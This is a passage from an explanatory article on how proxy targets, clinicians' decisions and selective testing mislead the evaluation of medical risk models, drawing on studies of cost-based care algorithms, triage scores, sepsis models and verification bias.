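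The theorem concerns squared error, but Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found a similar pattern in AUROCs. They took 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county, with real data on later arrests, and simulated whether each person went on to commit a crime. The model that left out area ranked people better when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age and record, while the model that included area did better when they assumed those people were sufficiently more likely to offend. The simulation shows how much the result depends on this assumption, but it can't establish which assumption is right.

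Very old age may be a feature of this kind in triage. In Hong and colleagues' point scores, it is linked to a higher risk of death but a slightly lower chance of intensive care. Adding a yes-or-no feature for very old patients to a model of death could therefore make the model worse for planning intensive care beds. The same feature would be useful for predicting deaths, so whether to include it depends on how the hospital plans to use the score.

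Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, argue that developers can do better than drop the feature if they keep it and also model how the true outcome leads to the proxy. In the simulated example of crime and arrests, this approach predicted more accurately than the model without the neighbourhood. They also applied it to diabetes, where surveys record only whether a doctor has diagnosed the disease. Their model assumes that people without health insurance need more severe symptoms before they get a diagnosis, and it uses public health research to set how much more severe. The method needs this outside knowledge because data on diagnoses alone cannot show how many people have undiagnosed diabetes. Where the knowledge is weak, they recommend checking how much the predictions change under different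 assumptions.

### Health costs as a proxy for illness

The best-known medical case of a misleading target is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. These programmes have few places. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The algorithm did not use race as a feature. It used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs in the next year, and the health systems treated this prediction as a measure of need.

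The algorithm predicted costs, its target, well for both Black and White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues report that patients at the median score went on to cost an average of $5,147 if they were Black and $4,995 if they were White. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. A gap between the groups appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with measures of health. Black patients had systolic blood pressure 5.7 points higher than White patients with the same scores, as well as more severe diabetes and more kidney failure and anaemia.

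The bias arises because, among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Everyone in the data had insurance, but poorer patients can have more trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to lower trust among Black patients and to differences in how doctors treat them. A model that predicts costs accurately reproduces these differences, so better cost predictions would not have removed the bias.

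To estimate how the bias affected the programme, the researchers looked at patients above the 97th percentile of scores, whom the algorithm selected automatically. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined costs with the number of active chronic conditions.

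Costs and illness are strongly correlated overall because sicker people receive more care. A single AUROC for illness across all patients could therefore be fairly high even if the model ranked one group too low throughout. The covariance in the formula is also an average over all patients, so it can obscure a failure in a minority of them.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic copy of these data to test their advice about features. They trained two models to predict costs. One used all 150 available features, including race, age, sex and past spending, and the other used only the 128 that described the patient's current health. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more patients who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. It also selected more Black patients. Removing the 22 features made the model worse at predicting costs but better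 at finding the people the programme was for, without requiring data on a new outcome. Because they removed all 22 together, the comparison does not show which ones had made the selection worse.

### Triage scores on three outcomes

The benchmark by Xie and colleagues allows a similar comparison for triage because it tests several existing scores on more than one outcome in the same Boston patients. These include the nurse's ESI level and scores such as the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) and the Cardiac Arrest Risk Triage score (CART), which add up points mainly for abnormal vital signs. A patient's scores stay the same whatever the outcome, whereas the benchmark's machine learning models were trained separately for each outcome.

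| Score or model | Hospital admission | Death or early ICU transfer | Return within 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESI | 0.711 | 0.804 | about 0.44 |
| NEWS | 0.581 | 0.634 | not reported |
| CART | 0.675 | 0.707 | not reported |
| Random forest, one per outcome | 0.819 | 0.875 | 0.666 |
| Gradient boosting, one per outcome | 0.819 | 0.880 | 0.700 |
| ETHOS | 0.912 | 0.937 | 0.740 |

All three fixed scores rank patients better for the critical outcome than for admission. ESI levels 1 and 2 are meant for patients in danger, but hospitals admit people for many reasons besides immediate danger. *Emergency department triage prediction of clinical outcomes using machine learning models* (Raita, Goto and colleagues, 2019) reports the same pattern in a national sample of 135,470 American visits. A model that used only the ESI level had an AUROC of 0.74 for critical care and 0.69 for admission, compared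 with 0.86 and 0.82 for a neural network that used the full triage record.

Xie and colleagues give no AUROC for the ESI on return visits, but their counts by level imply a value of about 0.44, meaning that patients rated more urgent were slightly less likely to return. Level 1 accounts for 5.7% of visits but only 3.0% of returns, while level 3 accounts for 54% of visits and 64% of returns. Much of this reversal arises because the most urgent patients are usually kept in hospital rather than sent home. If all the returns followed a discharge home, the AUROC among discharged patients was about 0.55. Either way, the ESI is good at finding critical illness but has almost no value for predicting who will return.

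The models trained on return visits did better than that, but still much worse than on the other outcomes, even though they predicted at the end of the visit, with more information. The patient's time in the department was among their most important features, and the ESI level was not relevant. Return visits are hard to predict from these records with any model. A low AUROC after a change of target can therefore mean that the old ranking is wrong for the new outcome, that the new outcome is hard to predict, or both. Training a second model on the new outcome with the same features separates the two explanations, as the best possible ranking did in the example with four groups.

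Newer models have raised the benchmark's 2022 figures without changing the order of the outcomes. *Foundation Model of Electronic Medical Records for Adaptive Risk Estimation* (2025) reports results for ETHOS, a foundation model, meaning one trained broadly on medical records instead of on one prediction task. ETHOS reached 0.912 for admission and 0.937 for the critical outcome, but only 0.740 for return visits.

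### A sepsis model on three definitions of sepsis

A change of target can also lower the AUROC only slightly, or even raise it. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. No single test identifies it, so hospitals and researchers use several definitions that a computer can apply to medical records. Earlier evaluations of a widely used sepsis model from the software company Epic reported AUROCs from 0.62 to 0.83 for its first version, and one of them found only 0.47 when it counted just the predictions made before treatment began. Because the evaluations differed in both their hospitals and their definitions, it was impossible to tell which difference affected the AUROC.

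Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested one model against three definitions of sepsis in the same patients. They used the second version of the Epic model, an ensemble of decision trees, which they had trained on about 250,000 hospital visits from early 2023 to predict Sepsis-3, the definition most common in research. From March to August 2024, the model scored patients in nine hospitals of one Massachusetts health system every 15 minutes. Clinicians did not see the scores, so the scores could not affect treatment. The researchers compared the scores with Sepsis-3; with SEP-1, on which American hospitals base their quality reports; and with the Adult Sepsis Event (ASE), which public health officials use to track how common sepsis is.

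| Definition | Share with sepsis, all visits | AUROC, all visits | ECE, all visits | Share with sepsis, admitted from ED | AUROC, admitted from ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 (training target) | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.05 | 10.0% | 0.75 |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.07 | 4.5% | 0.84 |
| ASE | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.06 | 7.0% | 0.69 |

The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, a definition of sepsis it was not trained on. The average patient with sepsis scored higher than about 93% of all patients under SEP-1, 88% under Sepsis-3 and 84% under ASE. Calibration error was smallest on the definition used for training, so changing the target can improve a model's ranking of patients while making its calibration worse.

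A likely reason for the high AUROC on SEP-1 is that this definition requires at least two signs of inflammation, such as a fast heartbeat or an abnormal temperature, as well as organ dysfunction. The model's inputs include such measurements, so patients who meet the definition should be easy to identify. ASE, however, requires several days of antibiotics, which depend partly on decisions clinicians make after the prediction.

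The definitions also place the start of sepsis at different times. Dutta and colleagues used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, or before discharge if it never did. The median time from arrival to the start of sepsis was 5.8 hours under SEP-1, 4.1 hours under Sepsis-3 and 1.7 hours under ASE. Patients with sepsis under ASE had the least time to reach a high score, so changing the definition changed the scores as well as the labels. Some of the difference in AUROC may come from this difference in timing rather than from the illness each definition describes.

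The three definitions still describe the same illness. A patient at high risk under one is usually at high risk under the others, so the covariance between rank and risk stays large. Death and intensive care are less closely related.

Every AUROC was lower among the 43,247 patients admitted from the emergency department than among all visits. The AUROC for Sepsis-3, the model's own target, fell by 0.14, a larger change than any switch of definition produced among all visits. About two-thirds of all visits ended with the patient going home, and only 374 of those 135,163 patients met the Sepsis-3 definition. Leaving them out removes many patients whom the model could easily rank below those with sepsis. AUROCs also varied more by definition among the admitted patients, from 0.69 for ASE to 0.84 for SEP-1.

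## Admission and treatment decisions inside the data

Admission to a hospital or an intensive care unit, unlike death, is a decision, and the patient's risk is one of several reasons for it. A model that predicts admission therefore partly predicts how clinicians and hospitals behave. Treatment decisions also affect the other outcomes in the record, because patients receive treatment between triage and recovery or death.

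### Admission as a threshold decision

A simple rule covers many of the reasons for admitting someone. Let r be the clinician's estimate of the patient's risk of dying soon if sent home, and let e be the share of that risk that hospital care would remove. The expected benefit of admission is then r × e, and the clinician admits the patient if

r × e > t

where t is the threshold, the smallest benefit that justifies a bed. The threshold rises when beds are scarce. The estimate r depends on the recorded features and on anything else the clinician notices. Here are six invented patients, with benefits and thresholds in percentage points of risk.

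| Patient | Risk if sent home | Share care would remove | Benefit | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe pneumonia | 20% | 1/2 | 10 | 1 | admit |
| Advanced cancer, near death | 40% | 1/50 | 0.8 | 1 | home |
| Chest pain | 3% | 1/2 | 1.5 | 1 | admit |
| Chest pain, hospital full | 3% | 1/2 | 1.5 | 2 | home |
| Chest pain, hospital full, grey and sweating | 8% | 1/2 | 4 | 2 | admit |
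| Sprained wrist | 0.01% | 0 | 0 | 1 | home |

The patient with cancer has the highest risk of death but goes home, because hospital care would change little. The first two patients with chest pain have the same risk but opposite admission labels, because one of them came when the hospital was full. The third has the same recorded features as the other two, but the clinician saw that the patient was grey and sweating, and nobody recorded it. Ranking this group by true risk of death gives an AUROC of 0.61 for admission. If a model uses only the record, the three patients with chest pain get the same score, and the AUROC is 0.56.

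The two rankings can differ even if risk is the only reason for admission. Suppose that e and t are the same for everyone and that clinicians see only what they record. They then admit every patient above a certain risk, and a perfect model of admission scores these patients 1 and everyone else 0. Admitted patients with risks of 5% and 50% therefore get the same score. For a yes-or-no score, the AUROC is the average of the sensitivity (the share of patients with the outcome who score 1) and the specificity (the share without it who score 0). If clinicians admit 500 of 1,000 patients, including 40 of the 42 who die, the sensitivity is 0.95 and the specificity is 0.52, so the model's AUROC for death is 0.74.

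Disagreement among clinicians can improve this ranking. If some clinicians admit patients once their risk reaches 2% and others wait until it reaches 10%, a patient at 5% is admitted some of the time and a patient at 50% always is. The probability of admission then rises with risk, so a model can learn part of the order. This probably helped the logistic regression trained on ICU admission in the simulation by Sadhuka and colleagues, where each simulated clinician saw a slightly different risk. The benefit disappears if the threshold varies with a recorded feature. For example, if a hospital admits fewer patients at night and the model uses the hour of arrival, night patients get lower scores than day patients with the same risk of death.

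### Admission rates and deaths after discharge

Hospitals differ greatly in how many emergency patients they admit. *Early death after discharge from emergency departments* (Obermeyer, Cohn and colleagues, 2017) covers American visits from 2007 to 2012 in a 20% sample of people insured by Medicare, the public programme mainly for older people. It excludes patients aged 90 or over, nursing home residents and anyone with a diagnosed life-limiting illness, so that few of the remaining deaths would be expected. Of 10.1 million visits that ended in discharge, 12,375 (0.12%) led to a death within seven days, which is equivalent to about 10,000 deaths a year nationally.

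The researchers then sorted hospitals into fifths by their admission rates.

| | Lowest fifth of admission rates | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Patients sent home | 85% | 44% |
| Deaths within 7 days among patients sent home | 0.27% | 0.08% |
| Deaths within 7 days among all patients | 0.3% | 1.0% |

These figures imply that roughly three-quarters of early deaths followed a discharge home at the hospitals with the lowest admission rates, compared with about one in thirty at the hospitals with the highest rates. A data set that records only deaths in hospital would therefore miss most early deaths in the first group and very few in the second.

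In the same figures, admitted patients were only about twice as likely as those sent home to die within a week at the hospitals that admitted the fewest patients, and about 20 times as likely at the hospitals that admitted the most. A model that copied the admission decisions exactly would have an AUROC for early death of about 0.55 in the first group and 0.70 in the second. Hospital care presumably prevented some deaths among admitted patients, so the decisions probably followed the underlying risk more closely than these values suggest. Even so, a model could predict admission perfectly and still rank patients by their risk of early death little better than chance.

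A different threshold alone would not easily produce this pattern. If two hospitals had similar patients and differed only in t, the one with the higher threshold would admit only the sickest, and more of its inpatients would die. But inpatient mortality was 3.4 times lower at the hospitals that admitted the fewest. Obermeyer and colleagues infer that hospitals with high admission rates were also better at identifying the patients in danger. They suggest some practical reasons. Where no doctor on the staff looks after inpatients full time, an emergency physician who wants to admit someone must first find a family doctor willing to visit the ward, which raises the threshold. Some departments also lack specialists or scanners, which makes their estimates of risk worse.

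The early deaths were also more common after some complaints than others. Confusion and other altered mental states were 4.4 times as common among the patients who died as among all other visits, breathlessness was 3.1 times as common, and chest pain was 0.8 times as common. Doctors may give more attention to pain, or the standard tests for heart attacks may work well. In either case, the relation between admission and risk depends on the complaint, and a model trained on admissions would learn these differences.

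The researchers warn that their data are not evidence of error, since insurance claims cannot show whether a hospital stay would have saved anyone. Other patients die after discharge from illnesses their doctors knew about. *Ambulatory Follow-up and Outcomes Among Medicare Beneficiaries After Emergency Department Discharge* reports 30-day mortality of 1.4% among Medicare patients aged 65 and older in general, across 6.7 million visits that ended in discharge.

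### Information outside the risk score

When doctors admit only one of two patients with identical records, they may have noticed something important, or they may have decided more or less at random. In *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), Alur, Laine and colleagues devised a test to distinguish these cases and applied it to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. For such patients, guidelines recommend the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which uses nine characteristics, including blood pressure, pulse, haemoglobin and fainting. The score runs from 0 to 23, and patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

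The researchers counted three adverse outcomes: an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, and a return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. About 42% of patients had at least one, but doctors admitted 86%. The table compares the doctors' decisions with simple rules based on the score. The last column shows the average of sensitivity and specificity, which equals the AUROC of a yes-or-no decision.

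| Who goes to a ward | Share admitted | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC, adverse outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 0.97 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

Doctors missed almost nobody but admitted many patients unnecessarily. That may be sensible when a missed bleed can kill, but it makes their decisions a poor way to rank patients by risk. A model that reproduced those decisions exactly would have an AUROC of 1 for admission and 0.62 for adverse outcomes. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score, used as a ranking instead of a single cut-off, has an AUROC of about 0.83 for adverse outcomes, estimated by joining the points that Alur and colleagues report.

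Doctors can still have information that the score lacks. The test starts from the hypothesis that they do not, which means that the decision and the outcome are independent among patients with the same features x:

outcome ⊥ decision | x

The researchers formed pairs of patients who were identical on all nine characteristics. If the hypothesis holds, swapping the two decisions within a pair should make the doctors look better as often as it makes them look worse. A swap matters only if exactly one patient in the pair was admitted and exactly one had an adverse outcome. Of 1,000 pairs, 44 met both conditions, and in 42 of those the doctors had admitted the patient with the adverse outcome. If the hypothesis were true, a result this one-sided in the doctors' favour would occur less than once in a billion tries.

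The result applies to the nine characteristics, which are only a small part of most hospital records. Blood thinners, for example, make severe bleeding more likely, but the score does not include them. A doctor can ask about them, and a model could use them if it had a complete list of the patient's medicines. A model with more features might therefore remove part of the doctors' advantage.

Admission can also help create the outcome. A specialist can perform an urgent procedure on an admitted patient, whereas a similar patient at home may stop bleeding without one and never count as a case. Alur and colleagues reply that a specialist usually decides on the procedure, not the emergency doctor, and that their outcome includes patients who return after discharge. This only reduces the problem, and they acknowledge that their test does not allow for decisions that affect the outcome. The 42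 pairs are therefore strong evidence that the decisions and the outcomes are connected, but weaker evidence that foresight fully explains the connection.

### Models trained to predict admission

Admission has become fairly easy to predict. In *Serial 12-Lead Electrocardiogram–Based Deep-Learning Model for Hospital Admission Prediction*, Altintepe and Ozyoruk (2025) selected 30,421 stays from the same Boston database that Sadhuka and colleagues used. The patients had chest pain, breathlessness or fainting, and at least one electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. A random forest with 353 features predicted admission with an AUROC of 0.886. A neural network that also used the ECG recordings and repeated vital signs reached 0.911, about the same as the foundation model ETHOS achieved across all kinds of visits. Among the 11,273 stays with at least two ECGs, the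 random forest reached 0.911 and the neural network 0.924.

A random forest can predict an outcome in these records well if it has plenty of features and is trained and tested on that outcome. But many of those features describe what clinicians did, including the medicines a patient received in the department, the outcome of the previous visit and whether each of nine laboratory tests had a result. A doctor who orders a lactate test already suspects something serious, so the order helps to predict admission whatever the result.

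The time of the prediction matters for the same reason. The models made their predictions after a patient's last ECG, which was within about 18 minutes of triage for half of the stays. For a quarter, it was more than five hours after triage, when the doctor might have been close to a decision. Some of the models' accuracy may therefore reflect a decision already in progress. This is not a problem for a hospital that wants to prepare beds, but Altintepe and Ozyoruk do not test how well their scores rank deaths, and the examples above show that a high AUROC for admission does not establish this.

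### Pneumonia patients with asthma

Clinicians' decisions also affect death as a prediction target, though less directly than they affect admission. The deaths in a hospital's records are those that occurred despite treatment. If a patient's risk without care is r and care removes a share e of it, the risk that appears in the data is r × (1 − e). Clinicians admit patients for whom the reduction in risk, r × e, is large, so the recorded risk is furthest below the untreated risk for the patients who gain most from care.

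The classic example comes from a 1990s project to identify pneumonia patients who could safely recover at home. Cooper and colleagues (1997) compared several machine learning methods for predicting which patients would die. One method produced readable rules, including one that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. But doctors knew that pneumonia is especially dangerous for people with asthma. Caruana and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

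Suppose the risk of death without treatment is 10% for most pneumonia patients and 15% for those with asthma. Most patients get ordinary care, which removes a fifth of the risk, while those with asthma get intensive care, which removes two-thirds. The recorded death rates are then 8% and 5%. A model trained on these records correctly predicts a lower death rate for patients with asthma, as long as they keep getting intensive care. If a hospital used the model's scores to decide whom to send home, it would send patients with asthma home first, even though they have the higher risk without treatment.

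Testing the model on other patients from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem, because they received the same care. The asthma rule would even improve its AUROC in that test. Death under current care and death without care are different targets, although a table would record both as "died". The model fails only when its scores begin to change who receives care.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, but the researchers judged them too risky to use on patients. They could remove a bad rule they could read, but a network might contain similar patterns that nobody had found. Caruana and colleagues later applied a more transparent type of model to pneumonia data. This model adds up a separate curve for each feature, along with some combinations of two features, so a doctor can see the effect of asthma and delete or redraw it. Such edits correct only the patterns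 a doctor recognises as wrong, and they do not reveal the true risk of sending patients with asthma home, because hospitals rarely did so.

### Sepsis predictions before treatment

Treatment can also enter a model through its features. The first version of Epic's sepsis model was a logistic regression whose inputs included whether a patient had received antibiotics. Doctors give antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the score could rise because a doctor had already recognised the illness. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's accuracy came after that point. They used 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis.

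The model gave each patient a new score every 20 minutes, and Kamran and colleagues took the highest one. The AUROC was 0.87 when they used all scores up to discharge, and 0.62 when they used only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. But in 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had already ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test by the time the patient met the criteria. When the researchers also excluded every score after the first such order, the AUROC fell to 0.47. At the hospital's alert threshold, 5% of the patients flagged in this early period had sepsis, about the same share as among all patients.

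Losing information about treatment explains only part of the fall. Earlier in a stay, the record also contains fewer measurements of any kind. For comparison, the researchers trained a simple model on vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This suggests that more than half of the Epic model's drop from 0.62 to 0.47 came from having less data or from the greater difficulty of early prediction, and the rest from its dependence on clinicians' actions.

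Using each patient's highest score may also explain how the AUROC could fall below 0.5. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, while patients without it stayed for a median of 86 hours. Patients without sepsis therefore had more scores, and so more chances to reach a high one.

Late predictions were a problem elsewhere too. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 visits to two Houston emergency departments using the same version. The model produced alerts for 2,253 patients with sepsis, and half of these alerts came after the sepsis had begun. Even an alert at the recorded onset may be too late to help. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have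 started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition.

In 2022, Epic released the second version, which is the one in the study by Dutta and colleagues. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits in four health systems. The table compares their results with those from the earlier Michigan study.

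| Model and health system | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before clinicians acted |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Michigan | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Model without orders, Michigan | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Version 2, Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Version 2, Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Version 2, Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Version 2, MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The second version's AUROC falls by at most 0.03 when the researchers exclude scores calculated after clinicians acted. The two studies define sepsis differently, so the table only approximates the improvement. But Wong and colleagues also ran the first version on their own patients. Its AUROCs were 0.65 to 0.84 before patients met the sepsis criteria, and it did worse than the second version at every site. The failure that Kamran and colleagues found was therefore largely specific to the first version, and a better model can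 avoid most of it.

Some of the new accuracy may still come from clinicians' decisions, because the second version's alerts were live during the study. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and these orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, so the alert itself can make a patient more likely to meet that definition. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the model was introduced, which suggests this effect was small. The researchers also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site. In the trial by Dutta and colleagues, where clinicians never saw the scores, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 held up before the first order for cultures or antibiotics but fell from 0.89 to 0.75 before the first lactate test.

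A model that ranks patients usefully can also produce mostly false alerts. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients the second version flagged had sepsis.

### Recovery after cardiac arrest

Stopping treatment can hide how well a patient might have done, much as intensive treatment hid how dangerous an illness was in the pneumonia data. Many people whose hearts have been restarted remain in a coma, and doctors and families must decide whether to continue life support. If they stop it, the patient usually dies, and nobody learns whether that patient would have woken up. Counting all such deaths as failures to recover would train a model largely to predict when doctors stop treatment. If doctors then withdrew treatment because of the model's low scores, the resulting deaths would make its predictions look correct.

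*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 patients at one American hospital who were unconscious after cardiac arrest. The outcome was clear for 1,068 of them, of whom 726 regained consciousness and left the hospital alive and 342 did not recover. The other 1,429 have no usable outcome. In 867 of these cases, life support ended because the outlook seemed poor, and in 562, organ failure or another cardiac arrest occurred before it was clear whether the patient would recover. At least three experts reviewed each of the 1,429 cases and estimated the chance that the patient would have recovered with continued treatment. Most of their estimates were 1% or less.

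The researchers trained some models only on the known outcomes. Others also learned from the experts' estimates. Their neural network minimised

error on known outcomes + λ × squared distance from the experts' average

where a larger λ pulls its predictions closer to the experts. A second setting gave extra weight to the known patients who did not recover, which also lowers the predicted chances. In the table, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted chance of recovery and what happened (0 or 1), so lower is better. The last column shows how far the predictions were from the experts' average.

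| Model | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Distance from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, known outcomes only | 0.871 | 0.120 | 0.405 |
| Decision trees with expert estimates | 0.878 | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| Neural network, known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Neural network, moderate pull to experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Neural network, strong pull to experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

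The five models have almost the same AUROC. But for patients with unknown outcomes, the neural network trained only on known outcomes differed from the experts by an average of 41 percentage points, while the one with the strongest pull differed by 5. The first network learned from a group in which 68% recovered, then gave fairly high chances of recovery to patients whom the experts considered nearly hopeless. A hospital that compared the models only by AUROC on known outcomes would have no reason to prefer one, although a family might be given a very different prognosis depending on which model the hospital chose.

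Pulling the networks towards the experts' estimates made their predicted probabilities much less accurate. Both networks trained this way ranked the patients well, but their Brier scores were worse than the 0.22 that would come from giving every patient with a known outcome the same 68% chance of recovery. The strongest pull moved nearly all predictions towards zero, including those for patients who recovered. It also blurred the distinction between patients whom all the experts rated at 1% or less and those whom they all rated higher. Since most expert estimates were tiny, a model can come close to them on average by predicting a tiny chance for everyone.

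The last column measures how large the predictions are, not how they rank patients, so the study shows poor calibration more clearly than poor discrimination. Shen and colleagues stress that the experts may be wrong. If the experts share the pessimism that led doctors to stop treatment, a model that agrees with them will repeat it, and no one can tell from the deaths that followed whether the experts were right.

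## Outcomes missing for patients sent home or not tested

For some diseases, only one test gives a definite answer, and doctors order it for few patients. When someone may be having a heart attack, an electrocardiogram (ECG) and a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, can raise or lower a doctor's suspicion. But to see whether an artery is blocked, a cardiologist has to insert an instrument into the heart's arteries, inject dye and take X-rays. This procedure, called catheterisation, costs tens of thousands of dollars and can damage an artery or cause a stroke. Most patients never have it, so a model trained on its results learns only from patients whom doctors already suspected of having a blockage.

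Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) showed in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* that a model can estimate risk perfectly among patients who had the test and still rank the untested patients in reverse order of risk.

### Verification bias

Medical statisticians first met this problem when evaluating single tests. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* gives the example of the exercise stress test, which checks for signs of a blocked artery while the heart is working hard. Doctors usually send patients with a positive result to catheterisation, but send those with a negative result only if something else suggests disease. A study that counts only catheterised patients therefore has verification bias. One review found this bias in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

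Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a blockage. The stress test is positive in 80 of them and in 90 of the other 900, so its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 90%. Doctors catheterise all 170 patients with a positive result and a random tenth of the 830 with a negative result, which adds 2 patients with a blockage and 81 without. Among the catheterised patients, sensitivity appears to be 80 / 82, or 98%, and specificity 81 / 171, or 47%. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes the same general pattern, in which the estimated sensitivity is too high and the estimated specificity too low.

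In this example, each catheterised patient with a negative result stands for ten, so counting each of them ten times restores the true figures. Like this correction, many published ones, including the resampling methods in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025), assume that outcomes are "missing at random". That is, among patients with the same recorded data, those who had the definitive test are no more or less ill than those who did not. The assumption fails if doctors choose patients for the test because they look unwell in ways that nobody records.

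### How a normal ECG becomes a warning sign

Verification bias distorts the evaluation of an existing test. Schubert and colleagues ask what happens when a model learns from the selected patients. They distinguish blocked arteries that change the ECG, which a model can learn to recognise, from those that leave it looking normal, which are unrecoverable for a model that has only the ECG. If unrecoverable cases are equally common whatever the ECG shows, then among all patients the ECG carries no information about them.

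Doctors catheterise most patients with an alarming ECG, whatever else they find. They catheterise a patient with a normal ECG only if something else is alarming, such as the symptoms or the troponin level. Patients with unrecoverable disease have such signs more often than healthy patients. Patients tested despite a normal ECG are therefore unusually ill as a group, and a model trained on tested patients learns to treat a normal ECG as a sign of disease.

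Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Let u be the share of all patients with unrecoverable disease. For patients with ECG x, let a(x) be the chance of a test if they have this disease and b(x) the chance if they do not. The odds of unrecoverable disease are then

among tested patients: u / (1 − u) × a(x) / b(x)

among untested patients: u / (1 − u) × (1 − a(x)) / (1 − b(x))

In the most selective setting of a simulation by Schubert and colleagues, about 31.8% of patients have unrecoverable disease, so the initial odds are 0.47. An alarming sign outside the ECG is present in 90% of these patients and in 10% of the others. Doctors test 90% of patients with the sign. Among patients without it, they test 5% of those whose ECG looks normal and 90% of those whose ECG looks most abnormal.

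For a normal ECG, a is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.815, and b is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135. Among tested patients, the odds rise to 0.47 × 0.815 / 0.135 = 2.8, a probability of 74%. Among untested patients, they fall to 0.47 × 0.185 / 0.865 = 0.10, a probability of 9%. For the most abnormal ECG, a and b are both 0.9, so the probability stays at 32% in both groups.

The simulation also adds the visible kind of disease, which affects 5% of the remaining patients with a normal ECG and 35% of those with the most abnormal one. The table applies these rates to 1,000 patients with each ECG result.

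| | Normal ECG, tested | Normal ECG, untested | Abnormal ECG, tested | Abnormal ECG, untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 351 | 649 | 900 | 100 |
| Unrecoverable disease | 259 | 59 | 286 | 32 |
| Visible disease | 5 | 30 | 215 | 24 |
| Share with either | 75% | 14% | 56% | 56% |

A model trained on the tested patients learns a risk of 75% for a normal ECG and 56% for an abnormal one. Among the untested patients, the true risks are 14% and 56%, so the model wrongly ranks those with a normal ECG as higher risk. Its AUROC for these 749 patients is 0.34. More data from tested patients would not help, because the model's estimates for them are already correct.

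The reversal happens because the ratio a / b is 6 for one ECG and 1 for the other. If doctors ignored the ECG, the ratio would be the same for everyone, and the model would overestimate all risks but keep them in the right order. If they looked only at the ECG, a and b would be equal, and testing would not change the odds. The effect therefore occurs only when both the ECG and other information influence the decision. Epidemiologists call it collider bias. When two things both affect who enters a data set, they become associated within it, even if they are unrelated outside it. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, warned of this bias in research on people who had been tested for the virus or admitted to hospital.

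In a Swedish study of pregnant women, the association between smoking and a positive COVID-19 test differed with the testing rule. *The association between maternal characteristics and SARS-CoV-2 in pregnancy* (Örtqvist, Magnus and colleagues, 2022) found that smokers had less than half the odds of a positive test (an odds ratio of 0.46) where testing was mostly for women with symptoms. Where hospitals tested every woman they admitted, the ratio was 1.06. Since the comparison group included women who had no test, smokers may have been tested less often. That bias would differ from the one in the ECG example, but it would also come from the decision to test.

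### The simulation and the weighting test

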